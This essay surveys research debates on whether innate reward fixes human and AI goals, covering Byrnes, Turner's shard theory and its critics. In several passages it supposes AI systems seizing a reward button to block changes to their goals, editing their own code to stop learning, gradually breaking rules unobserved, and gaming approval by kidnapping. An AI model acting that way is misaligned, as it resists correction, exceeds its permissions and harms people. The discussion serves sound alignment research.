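Byrnes claims that every goal originates in innate drives, and the loop gives those drives continuing control, because a thought lasts only while the steering subsystem gives it a positive valence. He does not claim that drives and goals have the same content. An innate circuit contains no concept of debt or freedom, so a woman who wants to be free wants something her drives can't represent.

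He is more cautious about where learning leads. In the discussion of *Inner alignment in the brain*, he wrote that the cortex's goals are related to subcortical reward but that this is "obviously not a deterministic process". The preprint makes the stronger claim that a powerful learning subsystem "will ruthlessly optimize its objective function". This is a claim about what learning converges to, and the argument from the regress of reasons can't support it.

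"Why do you care about that?" can be a request for a reason or for a history. A man who took up the piano for his mother's praise and now plays alone may answer that he just loves the music. That is his final reason, though the history goes back further, to a drive for approval or affection. He doesn't play to satisfy that drive, and he might go on playing if it faded. In Byrnes's own model, the music could have a high learned value that the steering subsystem merely passes on. The regress of such questions shows that reasons must end somewhere, but not that they end in an innate drive, even if every desire has a drive somewhere in its history.

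The same innate starting point can also lead to different results. Two young songbirds with the same innate tendency to copy will learn different songs from different tutors. Byrnes could correctly reply that the same rule is operating in both birds, but the song still depends on both the rule and the tutor.

The loop can also preserve early differences. The predictors get new evidence from the innate circuits only through an override, and a person usually has to try something to get one. If the thought of trying it has a negative valence, the cortex drops the thought and the estimate doesn't change. Byrnes uses "under-sculpting" for learning that stops too early, and "over-sculpting" for learning that continues until desires exploit flaws in the reward. Burns lost his fear because a teacher made him stay on the ladder. With the same innate circuits and a less stubborn teacher, he might have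 avoided ladders for the rest of his life.

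## The view that reward shapes goals without becoming them

Byrnes traces every goal to an innate drive, but he doesn't claim that people want reward itself. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, based an argument on this distinction in July 2022. He described reward as a quantity that can change a learner whether or not the learner wants the reward or knows about it. If so, the hypothalamus and brainstem could train every goal a person has without any of those goals being about reward.

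### Reward as a multiplier

Turner's clearest case is a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods, which engineers use to train robots and language models. The policy is the part of the learner that chooses actions, in other words the actor. In the simplest version, the learner updates its policy after each action as follows:

θ ← θ + αR∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the connection strengths in a neural network, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that makes that action more likely, α is a small step size, and R is the reward that followed.

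Suppose a cleaning robot has a single adjustable number θ, and picks up a piece of litter with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). For this policy, ∇log π for picking up the litter works out as 1 minus the current probability. Let θ start at 0, so that the robot picks up litter half the time, and let α be 1. After the robot picks up one piece, the reward has these effects:

| Reward R | New θ | New probability of picking up litter |
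|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 38% |

The reward sets the size and sign of the change, but the equation doesn't make it an input to the policy. If the situation s consists only of a camera image, the robot could end up collecting every piece of litter it meets without having any way to represent reward. An engineer could include the reward in s, and people can think about reward, so the equation allows a policy that aims at reward but doesn't require one.

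In a longer task, R is usually the total reward for the whole attempt, and it multiplies the term for every action in that attempt, including the useless ones. The actions that regularly lead to reward become more likely than the others only over many attempts. Working out which actions or thoughts led to the reward is called credit assignment, and much of Turner's argument depends on how this happens.

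The equation also shows how a behaviour can outlast its reward. If R is 0 from now on, θ never changes and the robot keeps collecting litter. But most practical versions subtract the reward the learner expected, rather like the prediction error δ, so a robot still in training would slowly lose the habit once the rewards stopped.

One commenter on Turner's argument suggested distinguishing the training algorithm's aim from that of the policy it produces. The algorithm pushes towards higher reward, while the policy may pursue something else, such as clean floors.

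### Would a trained agent want the reward button?

Turner's test for reward-seeking gives an agent a choice between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting the reward. An agent that reliably chooses the reward counts as a reward-seeker, even if nothing inside it represents reward explicitly.

Suppose a person trains the cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts litter in the bin, and the robot later becomes intelligent enough to learn what the button does. Turner doubts that it would want to press the button itself, because its training has strengthened responses to litter and bins, and pressing the button would mainly make it more likely to press the button again. A robot that cared about litter would foresee that pressing the button might lead it to stop collecting any, so it would leave the button alone. Turner thinks most people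 avoid hard drugs for a similar reason. They already care about other things, such as their dogs, and can foresee that the drugs would make them care less. Quintin Pope, who worked with him on these ideas, adds that the robot might still take control of the button to stop anyone else from changing its goals.

If the robot bumps into the button early in training, the update will make it do so again, and it won't yet have established goals that give it a reason to stop. Turner therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. His conclusion doesn't follow from the equation alone, because it also requires the learner to acquire other goals before it discovers a direct route to reward.

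A natural objection is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce policies whose goal is reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people don't pursue fitness. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one around, then training favours agents that go to red things as much as agents that seek reward.

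The commenter who made this objection replied that reward and success at the task rarely match perfectly. A person who rewards a robot by pressing a button makes mistakes, and might press it when the robot has swept litter under a rug. In such cases, a policy that aims at reward will get more of it than one that aims at clean floors. Turner's answer works best when these cases are rare in training or when the agent never happens to sweep litter under the rug.

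He is also untroubled by the mathematical proofs of convergence. They assume that the learner keeps trying everything, but he points out that an AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Learning also doesn't force people to cross the world for an extremely rewarding drug, though another commenter observed that some people do travel abroad for drugs.

The same critic who raised the problem of imperfect rewards also questioned Turner's use of people as evidence. He thought that human brains seem to do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward, and that a parent's wish for her children's success, or the fear of death, fitted poorly with a theory based on reward alone. If other processes help to produce those goals, then people's lack of interest in reward is weak evidence about an AI trained by reward alone. This objection doesn't support the claim that reward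 fixes people's goals, since any additional source of goals would make that less likely.

### What Turner has conceded

Turner accepts that some people care strongly about reward and that many care about it a little. One of his own examples fits awkwardly with his test. He expects that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over eating pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure stands in for reward, ordinary people are reward-seekers about pizza. Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error, so the example may not show this. But the father who would refuse a pill that made him feel as if his daughter had recovered would probably accept one that gave him the pleasure of eating pizza. The same person may want the reward in some cases and the thing itself in others.

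He has also narrowed the argument several times. He first wrote that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so an agent that never thought about reward beforehand could not become a reward-seeker. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim, because an update can also create new patterns of thought. He now says only that the most direct route to reward-seeking starts from decisions that already aim at reward. In September 2023 he added that the argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn what to do without using a model of the world to plan. People do plan with such a model, and critics reply that a planner whose model is good enough may well aim at reward.

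In 2025 he added that he hadn't originally understood what it would mean to train language models on human writing first. Such a model is trained on text about reward before it receives any, so it can already have thoughts about reward when training on human feedback begins, and that training may strengthen them. He thinks experiments are needed to settle the question. A similar point applies to an adult who has learned about dopamine and thinks of the next cigarette as a way to get some.

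### From a friend's smile to a lasting value

In September 2022 Pope and Turner turned the argument into a theory of how people acquire values, called shard theory. A shard is an influence on decisions, built up by past rewards and activated by particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a researcher, explains the idea with the example of a friend's smile.

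Suppose a student tells a joke at lunch and her friend smiles. The smile triggers reward in her brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to sit with him and thinking of telling the joke. The effect generalises, so when she sees him in a different café the next week, she feels more inclined to join him. After enough lunches, seeing him or getting a message from him tends to make her plan to spend time with him.

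Meanwhile, she has also been learning what her friend is like. Much of this learning needs no reward, because her cortex improves by predicting what he will do next. Her plans can use that knowledge. She knows he gets lonely on Sundays, so she rings him then. She visits him in hospital even when he is too ill to smile. The reward came from his smiles, but by now she has learned a goal that is about him.

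This shard competes with others. In the library before an exam, her wish to do well may be stronger, and she ignores his message. If he walks past the window, she may go out to him and regret it an hour later. Pope and Turner see such inconsistency as normal. They think a person has many such values, each tied to the circumstances in which it formed, and that many human biases result from how these values interact.

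But the same smiles could have taught her to want to be thought funny, or to want the warm feeling a smile gives her. Either goal would have led her to tell the same jokes at the same lunches and earned her the same reward. We could tell these goals apart only in a new situation, for example if he needed to hear bad news about his girlfriend. Shard theory explains how one history of reward could produce any of these goals, but it doesn't yet predict which one it will produce. Even a sympathetic commenter on Turner's argument said the existing account was vague and incomplete about which desires a given training history would produce.

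The view also leaves open how much control later rewards have. If her friend turned cruel, each bad lunch would weaken her wish to see him. If he moved to another country, they would have no more lunches, good or bad, and her wish to see him might last for decades. The learned goal can affect which rewards she later receives, because she chooses whom to have lunch with.

ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, raises a different objection: the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, or learning by association, but neglects top-down influences. The student might learn in one phone call that her friend has been stealing from her grandmother. Her feelings about him would probably change everywhere at once, at lunch and in the library, before she had received any reward or punishment in his company. A defender could say that the news activates an older and stronger value, such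 as her love for her grandmother. Even so, reasoning connected the news to that value, which a collection of separate habits could not have done.

### What the genome can and can't specify

Turner's case against innate goals starts from the wiring problem that Byrnes raised about debt. The main example in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) is the fear of death. Genes can't connect a fear circuit to the idea of death in advance, just as an engineer can't build a love of trees into an AI before training, when nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees.

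Genes can connect a circuit to cells in the retina, which are always in the same place, so an innate response to cute faces would not be hard to explain. But Turner infers that no innate circuit can directly detect that someone is thinking about her family, considering an affair, or talking to a person of higher status. If so, evolution can't have specified most human goals directly and must have relied on fairly simple reward circuits and learning.

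He considers whether ideas form in roughly the same arrangement in everybody, so that genes could specify the idea of a person by its position relative to other ideas. He cites people blind from birth as evidence against this. Their brains develop a very different layout, so a circuit built to use the usual position would miss the idea of a person. If such a circuit made people care about others, people born blind should lack that concern.

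In July 2022 Turner thought there was less than a 4% chance that evolution had found some other way to detect such thoughts. He soon raised his estimate to 8%, then lowered it to 3% in August. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because researchers had invented gradient routing, a method of steering what a network learns into chosen parts of it. He doesn't know whether genes do anything similar in the cortex, but a working engineering method makes the idea less far-fetched.

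Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Turner has misunderstood the problem evolution faced. Long before the cortex existed, animals had circuits that regulated their bodies and led them to seek food, avoid danger and reproduce. In Kulveit's theory, evolution could make the cortex learn to predict interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, and give it fixed expectations about that state, such as not being hungry. The cortex would then learn about food because food affects hunger, so evolution wouldn't have to find the idea of food in the cortex. The older circuits and the learned ideas would be connected from the start.

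In a later review of *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Kulveit argues that anyone can test whether just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off old fear responses in the body. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asked what evidence shows that genes have access to abstract ideas. The test can't settle this, because the thought would also cause fear if a predictor in the amygdala had learned to connect the two, as Byrnes proposes. Turner's theory allows for learned connections as well.

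Kulveit's proposal is more relevant to whether reward keeps controlling a person's goals. If the cortex organises its plans around bodily variables, hunger shapes what a person wants throughout life, and reward does more than start the process. This explanation works well for food. Kulveit thinks it also works for sex and love of family, but Turner couldn't see how bodily signals would make love of family any easier to specify.

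Other readers suggested indirect ways for genes to influence the content of goals. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, then learns to recognise it in detail. This innate rule is crude, but it operates at a time when that thing is nearly always the gosling's mother. Another reader described research suggesting that people have no innate fear of snakes as such, but that their visual system prioritises snake-like shapes, which makes the fear easier to learn. Genes could therefore influence goals by affecting what a young animal notices and when, without containing any concept of a mother or a snake. Much would still depend on the animal's surroundings, since a gosling that hatches in front of a farmer may follow the farmer instead.

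### Heritable values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied to shard theory in October 2022 in *The heritability of human values*, where he calls the theory a relatively "blank slate" account of human nature, one that gives genes too small a part. He cites a 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, that found an average heritability of 0.49. He puts the heritability of political values at about 0.4. Growing up in the same family usually made little difference.

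Heritability is a ratio:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance

A heritability of 0.4 means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in a trait within the group studied. It doesn't measure how innate the trait is. If everybody had the same innate thirst, its heritability would be zero, because there would be no variation to explain. A high heritability also doesn't imply that any gene represents the trait. Genes might make one person more anxious or curious than another, and so more likely to vote for a political party founded twenty years ago, but nobody has a gene for supporting that party.

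Miller also argues that the wiring problem proves too much. Genes build hearts and retinas without access to a finished one, so he sees no reason why they couldn't build values. Pope replied that the theory is about how genes influence values and doesn't predict any particular level of heritability. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation. The comparison with the heart also misses Turner's worry, which is that the neurons that represent death differ from person to person, whereas a heart has much the same structure in everybody.

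Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, offer Miller a better argument. They pointed out that genes can leave out any information that the environment will reliably supply. Every child sees objects fall when dropped, so genes needn't describe gravity. If every child also meets caregivers and rivals, then similar social goals could develop in nearly everyone, even though no gene specifies them. Turner's argument shows at most that genes don't contain these goals, and it doesn't establish how predictable the goals are.

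The heritability of behaviour also tends to rise with age, which Miller counts as further evidence against shard theory. If reward circuits only guided children's early learning and experience shaped them after that, he would expect heritability to fall. Byrnes finds the rise unsurprising. He imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who never hears any while growing up. As an adult she meets more people, reads more books, and eventually finds the ideas that suit her. People with similar reward functions would then end up living in similar ways, but only after they had had time to find what suited them.

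If Byrnes is right, differences in innate reward keep influencing which ideas a person adopts throughout life, and adults may end up closer to what their reward functions favour than children are. The twin studies don't show that innate reward is the cause, though. Genes also affect how fast people learn and what holds their attention, and either could make relatives more alike without any difference in reward. Byrnes says he doesn't yet know what sort of innate reward could make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism.

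### Values learned from other people's words

In 2023 Beren Millidge, a researcher who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, proposed that most human values come from culture. He argues that these values are mainly linguistic concepts, which the cortex learns by predicting what it hears and reads, much as a language model does, and that they are only loosely connected to innate drives. He describes the details as speculative and almost certainly wrong in places.

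A child hears people call some acts fair and others selfish long before she can work out a theory of fairness. Her cortex learns which words and actions go together, and "fair" ends up close to "good". At this stage she can predict what people will call fair without caring about fairness. Rewards such as praise then attach a positive value to the idea of fairness, and that value spreads to the many ideas close to it.

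Millidge uses this spreading to explain how ideologies form. Suppose a woman likes her party's schools policy and keeps hearing it mentioned together with the party's fishing policy. She may come to feel warmly about the fishing policy too, although she has never benefited from it or given fishing any thought. The warmth still originates in her reward system, but what she has heard determines which other policies it spreads to.

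He thinks that drives matter most when people are hungry, cold or in danger. When those needs are met, innate rewards become rare and give little guidance, so people ask what they should do and take the answer from their culture. He suggests two ways this answer could lead to action. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, could use its model of the world to find a plan that fits the description "what a good person would do here", and carry it out. Or the cortex, which provides some of the dopamine neurons' inputs, could influence them and so help produce the rewards that train it. In the second case, reward would still shape the cortex, but it would no longer come only from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

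Kulveit and Byrnes object that innate rewards don't become rare just because people have enough to eat. Comfortable people still want status, for example, and Byrnes puts the reward for impressing friends in the same category as the reward for eating when hungry. Millidge accepts that status is directly rewarding, but replies that people usually get it by living up to the values around them. The same drive can lead one person to give away money and another to buy a yacht, depending on what their neighbours admire.

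Byrnes also doubts that words are so important. People easily value one meaning of a word and not another, and some have trouble putting their values into words. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he means abstract ideas in the cortex, which language mostly matches and helps shape. This makes his claim more plausible but less distinctive, because Byrnes and Turner agree that people learn abstract ideas and come to value them.

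In the same exchange, Byrnes said he thinks that social drives and the situations he has been in led him to believe in acting with integrity. He now wants to do so for its own sake, and feels some motivation even when he is certain that nobody would find out. So the main defender of the view that all goals originate in drives accepts that such a goal can stop being a means to what the drive rewards. He and Millidge still disagree about how much influence the drive has afterwards.

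### Hawkins and the wish to be ruled by reason

Jeff Hawkins draws a sharper line than any of them between the cortex, which he calls the new brain, and the older structures beneath it, which he calls the old brain. The new brain learns a model of the world, and the old brain supplies urges such as hunger and lust. He hopes people will increasingly follow the new brain and give more weight to goals such as preserving knowledge than to those evolution favoured because they spread genes.

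However, Hawkins also says that a model of the world has no goals of its own. If so, the new brain can't be the source of the wish to preserve knowledge unless it has learned to value knowledge. Shard theory and Millidge's account each offer a way this could happen. For example, a girl whose father was delighted by her questions might grow up to love knowledge for its own sake, and that love would be a product of both the old brain and the new.

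Millidge also observes that many people say they would like to be governed less by instinct and more by deliberate planning. Kulveit doubts that this is typical, and suspects that plenty of people, including some very intelligent ones, would rather be more spontaneous. To explain why some people do want to be more deliberate, Byrnes suggests that the drive for status is a disproportionate source of our wishes about which desires to have, which would make those wishes look more orderly than the desires themselves. He borrows Scott Alexander's example of a man who keeps intending to study Swahili but never does, because he finds it rewarding to think of himself as someone who studies Swahili but doesn't find the studying rewarding. Both his plan and his laziness depend on what his brain finds rewarding, though the plan may feel to him like reason overruling laziness.

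## The view that further learning brings goals closer to the reward

Some researchers think that continued learning gradually moves a learner's goals towards whatever the reward system favours. They claim that a learner that predicts reward well, and uses those predictions to plan, will increasingly pursue reward, whatever it wanted at first. Suppose a student has learned a goal that is about her friend because he smiled at her jokes. On this view, another sixty years of learning would gradually shift that goal towards what her reward system favours. If these researchers are right, reward fixes the goals that learning approaches in the long run.

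### Herd's argument about capable planners

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who used to study dopamine and decision-making, accepts that a learner that only repeats what was rewarded before need not aim at reward. Turner has limited the argument of *Reward is not the optimization target* to learners trained without a model of the world. But people use such a model to make important decisions, and Herd expects any AI dangerous enough to worry about to use one too. A learner that plans with such a model compares outcomes by the reward it expects from them. As its predictions improve, its choices should come closer to those that yield the most reward.

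Herd admits that people are an awkward case for this argument. Some sacrifice their lives for others. Most say they would refuse to enter the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that replaces a person's life with a simulation of the most rewarding experiences possible. Herd answers that people do optimise for reward, but badly. A woman considering the machine pictures a few vivid outcomes, such as her children crying, and roughly averages how good or bad they feel, rather than adding up decades of simulated pleasure. Her children's grief outweighs the pleasure because it is so easy to picture, and someone who added up the rewards more accurately would be more likely to enter. Herd offers this as a theory, and says he isn't sure how anyone would test it.

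His explanation has a gap. Inside the machine, the woman would never learn that her children were crying, so their grief would not reduce her future reward. If she counts it anyway, either she is badly wrong about her own future or she isn't trying to add up her own reward. The second seems true of the father who refuses a pill that would make him feel as if his daughter had recovered. He understands that he would feel better, and a more accurate prediction wouldn't change his mind.

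Byrnes has a different account of what a planner evaluates. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he imagines that the thought of taking cocaine comes into Carol's head. Cocaine might in fact give her a great deal of reward, and she might know this. On his theory, her decision still depends on whether she finds the thought appealing or aversive at that moment. The difference between the two planners can be written like this:

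Herd's planner chooses the plan p with the highest E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | p].

Byrnes's planner keeps the thought with the highest V(thought) now.

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive moments, and V is the value learned so far. The two planners will behave much alike where experience has brought V into line with reward, but they can behave differently where it hasn't. Herd's planner could decide to take cocaine after reading a pharmacology textbook, while Carol could read the same textbook and still find the idea repulsive. If Byrnes is right about people, intelligence won't bring their goals closer to reward without the experiences that correct V.

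### A reward-follower inside a simpler learner

Even a learner trained without a model may develop an internal process that pursues reward. A critic of Turner's argument explains this with a network that chooses between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A network without memory learns to choose left. If its training then stops and the reward moves to the right lever, it will keep choosing left forever. A second network has a memory and a record of its recent rewards, and is trained by the same method while the reward moves back and forth. After training stops, this network might try the left lever five times without success and then switch to the right, even though its connections haven't changed. The training method contained no model of the levers, but it produced a network that tracks where the reward is.

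Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, built networks that do something like this. On each trial a network chose one of two arms, each with its own fixed chance of giving a reward. Its inputs were the trial number, its last action and the reward that followed. Every 100 trials, the researchers replaced the arms with a new pair with different chances. They trained the network on 20,000 pairs, froze its connections, and tested it on 300 more. The frozen network still worked out which arm of each new pair was better. The best five of 100 training set-ups missed less reward, on average, than two standard algorithms for such problems, but more than the mathematically optimal method. When the researchers removed reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance.

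So the frozen network was using reward to choose, which Turner's litter-collecting robot could not do. However, a test for reward-seeking would have to separate getting reward from choosing the better arm, and this experiment did not. This sort of training also doesn't always produce a network that pursues reward ideally. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the learned procedure approximates the best possible policy if the network is expressive enough and the training finds the global optimum, the best possible settings of the network's connections. The second condition is hard to meet in a large network.

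A learner can also develop an internal planner that does not plan for reward. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Its designers had given it no explicit model of the game. They trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity and found that the network represented, square by square, where it would later move and which way it would push each box. They could watch it form a route, detect that the route was blocked and replace it with a longer one. When they altered these representations, the network's moves changed accordingly.

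The decoded plans support the critic's claim that training without a model can produce planning. But the plans were about boxes and targets, and they don't show that the planner's goal is reward. The critic accepts that a learner may or may not come to pursue reward, depending on the network, the training data and how long the training lasts. He also points out that a method that plans with a model may produce a learner that doesn't pursue reward.

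### How experience moves a learned value

The case for convergence doesn't require a clever planner. It can start from the prediction-error rule in its simplest form, with α set to 0.2 and later rewards left out:

V ← V + 0.2(r − V)

After each experience, the learner moves its estimate V one fifth of the way towards the reward r it has just received. Imagine a man who has moved to a new town and eats lunch at a café where the food is worth 10 units of reward to him. He begins with an estimate of 0. His first visit raises it to 2, and later visits raise it to 3.6, 4.88, 5.90 and 6.72. After n visits with the same reward,

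Vₙ = r + (V₀ − r) × 0.8ⁿ

where V₀ is the estimate he began with. The gap between estimate and reward shrinks by a fifth each time, so with enough visits he will value the café at almost exactly what it gives him.

After his fifth visit the cook leaves, and the food becomes worth nothing to him. A second café across the road would give him 20, but he has never been inside.

| What has happened | Actual reward now | Learned value |
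|---|---|---|
| Five visits to the first café before the cook leaves | 10 | 6.72 |
| Five more visits after the cook leaves | 0 | 2.20 |
| No more visits after the cook leaves | 0 | 6.72 |
| No visits to the second café | 20 | 0 |

The exponent n counts visits, so his estimate doesn't change with time alone. If he stays away from the first café for thirty years, he will still remember it as worth 6.72. If he keeps going, his estimate will fall towards zero but never reach it. A man who always chose the café with the higher learned value would therefore keep going to the first café for the rest of his life, even though its lunches are worthless and the best food in town is across the road.

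He has to explore to find the better café, and one visit may not be enough. While the first café's value is still 6.72, one lunch at the second raises the second's value only to 4, so he goes back to the first. Another lunch at the second café raises its value to 7.2, and now he prefers it. If the cook had stayed and years of good lunches had brought the first café's value close to 10, he would need four lunches at the second, raising its value to 11.8, to prefer it. If he picks the second café at random one day in ten, those four lunches will take about forty days on average.

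The rule brings learned values closer to reward, but only for things the learner keeps trying. It also converges on the rewards that the surroundings offer, so if the town had only one café, he could not learn to prefer a second one, however much he explored.

### Does ordinary life supply enough exploration?

Byrnes thinks people's lives usually contain enough variety. He contrasts two kinds of reinforcement learning (RL): "RL with continuous learning", in which people keep adjusting to their innate rewards throughout life, and "RL learn-then-get-stuck", in which childhood habits become permanent. People who move house, change jobs or fall in love come across ways of living that suit them better, like the girl who discovers authoritarian ideas only as an adult. He compares this process to shaking a jar.

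He also argues that parents are badly placed to compete with a child's own reward system. A boy who enjoys thinking defiant thoughts might get a small reward from them 3,000 times a day, always for the defiant thought itself. His parents can praise him only a few times a day, and he may not even like the praise. They also can't see what he is thinking, so they may praise him just after he has got away with something.

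As evidence, Byrnes cites the fading effects of upbringing in twin studies and the large change in American opinion on gay marriage, though he exaggerates when he writes that almost nobody now opposes it. The change in opinion shows that adults go on learning. It gives less support to the idea that they are moving toward goals set by innate reward, because majority opinion has reversed since 1990, while innate rewards can't have changed much.

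Byrnes would not find this surprising, since he accepts that goals depend on the training environment as well as the reward function. He says that identical twins raised by different families in the same country have strikingly similar personalities, but that if Nelson Mandela had had an identical twin who lived his whole life among the Yanomami, an indigenous people of the Amazon, the twin would probably have had quite different goals. So on his view, goals converge towards what the reward function favours in a particular place and time, and childhood still matters less than many people suppose.

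One reader of Byrnes's essay replied that the space of possible rewards is so large that a person might need more than a lifetime to reach some parts of it, even if every part is reachable in principle. Some rewards also come only after long training. Someone who learned the violin as a child can enjoy playing it now, but an adult who never learned would need years of practice to find out whether they liked it, and will probably never start. Byrnes agrees that people miss rewards in this way, and gives becoming a soil conservation technician as one example. He treats such cases as exceptions, but their frequency is hard to estimate because people can't list the things they would have loved but never tried.

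Engineers can stop an artificial learner's values from moving towards its reward by switching off its learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, report that most deployed reinforcement learning systems have stopped learning, and argue that they should continue because their environments keep changing. If engineers take this advice, a system's values will keep moving towards its reward after its release.

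### Avoiding an experience on purpose

Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which a learner foresees that an experience would change its desires, doesn't want that change, and avoids the experience. Unlike the man in the new town, who misses the better café by accident, Byrnes avoids cigarettes on purpose. His innate reward system might rate them highly if he tried them, but he never does. The woman who refuses an opioid at a party may be doing the same.

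Any learner with long-term aims has a reason to avoid experiences that would change those aims, as Turner's robot does when it leaves the reward button alone. Byrnes imagines a man years into a disarmament project who refuses a drug or a meditation course that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he would then abandon the project. An AI might protect its goals more directly by editing its own code to learn more slowly or not at all.

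This complicates Herd's conclusion that more capable learners will pursue reward more strictly. A more capable learner is better at finding rewards, but it is also better at foreseeing and avoiding experiences that would change it. Which effect is stronger may depend on what the learner wanted when it gained this foresight. If it already cared about disarmament, greater intelligence could permanently keep its goals from moving closer to reward.

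Byrnes thinks the pressure to preserve one's goals is strong but not inevitable. Teenage radicals ask their friends to shoot them if they become conservative, yet plenty of people are glad that their desires have changed since they were twenty. A commenter replied that ordinary people may not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, and that a far more intelligent AI might. If so, people's relaxed attitude to changing their minds is weak evidence of how such an AI would behave.

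Irreversible actions are another gap in the learner's experience. When the learner tries an unfamiliar action, the result usually corrects its estimate. But if the action kills the learner, or leaves no one able to correct the learner, the correction comes too late.

### Fears that confirm themselves

People with a phobia of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones without becoming less afraid. This seems to contradict the simple rule, under which each encounter should bring the learned value closer to the truth. Byrnes explains the persistent fear by defer-to-predictor mode. The idea of a spider sets off dread, no innate circuit overrides it, and the dread itself then serves as confirmation for the predictor. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes the same pattern as a "trapped prior", a belief so strong that it distorts the evidence that would otherwise correct it.

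Using the earlier numbers, suppose a garden spider does nothing, so that its effect on a calm person would be worth 0, but a frightened person feels dread worth −10 at every encounter. Her learned value for going into the garden starts at 0, falls to −6.72 after five visits, and keeps falling towards −10. Her learning is working as it should, and the value is converging on the reward. But the reward now includes her own learned fear, so it is no longer what her innate circuits would produce in response to the spider alone.

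More experience of the same sort won't help her. She needs an encounter in which the dread fades while the spider is still there, which is roughly what happened to David Burns at the top of his ladder. Byrnes regards lasting phobias as exceptions. He says the same of regional accents, which may persist because part of the cortex learns much less after childhood. He thinks most learned desires continue to change. For example, an adult with clinical depression can lose interest in things he has loved since he was a boy, because he no longer enjoys doing them.

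### Compassion for distant aliens

In one of Byrnes's thought experiments, an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. Pressing it will put a slightly annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien so far away that nothing there can ever affect him. In return, Omega will prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV. Nobody will ever know. Byrnes presses the button. Omega returns every day with a worse bargain. By the tenth day, the button would vaporise a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's wife, and he refuses to press it.

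In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes compares himself with an AI whose reward depends only on what its trainers can observe. The AI breaks a minor rule to get something it wants, and nobody notices. That success makes breaking rules without getting caught a little more attractive, so the AI tries something slightly worse. After enough successes, it may be willing to do something terrible. Each step is ordinary reinforcement learning. Byrnes also got away with pressing the button on the first day, but he did not slide towards vaporising planets.

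Byrnes explains this by distinguishing two kinds of reward. A "behaviorist" reward depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. The reward involved in compassion is "non-behaviorist" because it also depends on what the person is thinking. When Byrnes thinks about the dying aliens, he feels displeasure as real and immediate as the pain of a stubbed toe, so the act is unpleasant for him even if nobody finds out.

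Innate circuits can't recognise an alien that has no face and speaks in gurgles, but they can recognise human faces, voices and touch. Byrnes proposes that they use these to train a predictor of whether a person is involved. If the predictor kept learning all the time, it would stop responding to thoughts of distant aliens, because those thoughts never come with a face or a voice. He suggests that the brain avoids this by changing the predictor only when other people are physically present. In the simple rule, the 0.2 becomes 0 when nobody else is there. The predictor still responds to thoughts, so the idea of a distant alien suffering can still hurt.

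If this account is right, people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even when betrayal would benefit them, because their compassion isn't updated while the friends are away. Byrnes calls the account oversimplified, and the predictor is still hypothetical. Rewards that depend on thoughts don't always encourage kindness. Byrnes also puts curiosity in this category, and he thinks it would make an AI harder to align.

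Another reader doubted that people are so reliably decent. He guessed that at least 1–5% would keep pressing the button, and he attributed good behaviour more to the police and to our dependence on one another. Byrnes largely agreed, but said he needs only some people to refuse, because he is trying to show that such a reward system is possible.

A commenter whose view resembles Millidge's raised a different objection. For most of history, slave owners lived beside the people they enslaved and saw them suffer daily, yet few objected. This is hard to explain if seeing faces and hearing voices trains compassion. The commenter thinks people instead learn much of their morality from culture, and gives utilitarianism as an example, since hardly anyone before the eighteenth century felt that all suffering counts equally. People who hear the arguments for this view often enough may come to feel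 that way.

Byrnes answered that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, especially from people they admire. Moral movements draw on feelings such as compassion, spite and righteous indignation, and no movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. But he added that where people end up is "perhaps underdetermined", which is a large concession if the question is whether reward fixes goals. Innate reactions could rule out the campaign about leaves and still allow a person to become either an abolitionist or a slave owner.

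### Too much updating or too little

Byrnes developed these ideas while thinking about a future AI that learns much as he believes the brain does. He sees one danger in letting the AI's desires keep updating and another in stopping the updates.

If learning continues, the danger is over-sculpting, in which the AI's desires come to fit even the parts of the reward function that its designers got wrong. For example, if engineers reward an AI whenever a person approves of its work, a sufficiently capable AI may discover that it can get approval by kidnapping the person's family. Byrnes compares the pressure towards such discoveries to a river that "wants to flow into the sea". Engineers can block one route, but the AI will tend to learn another.

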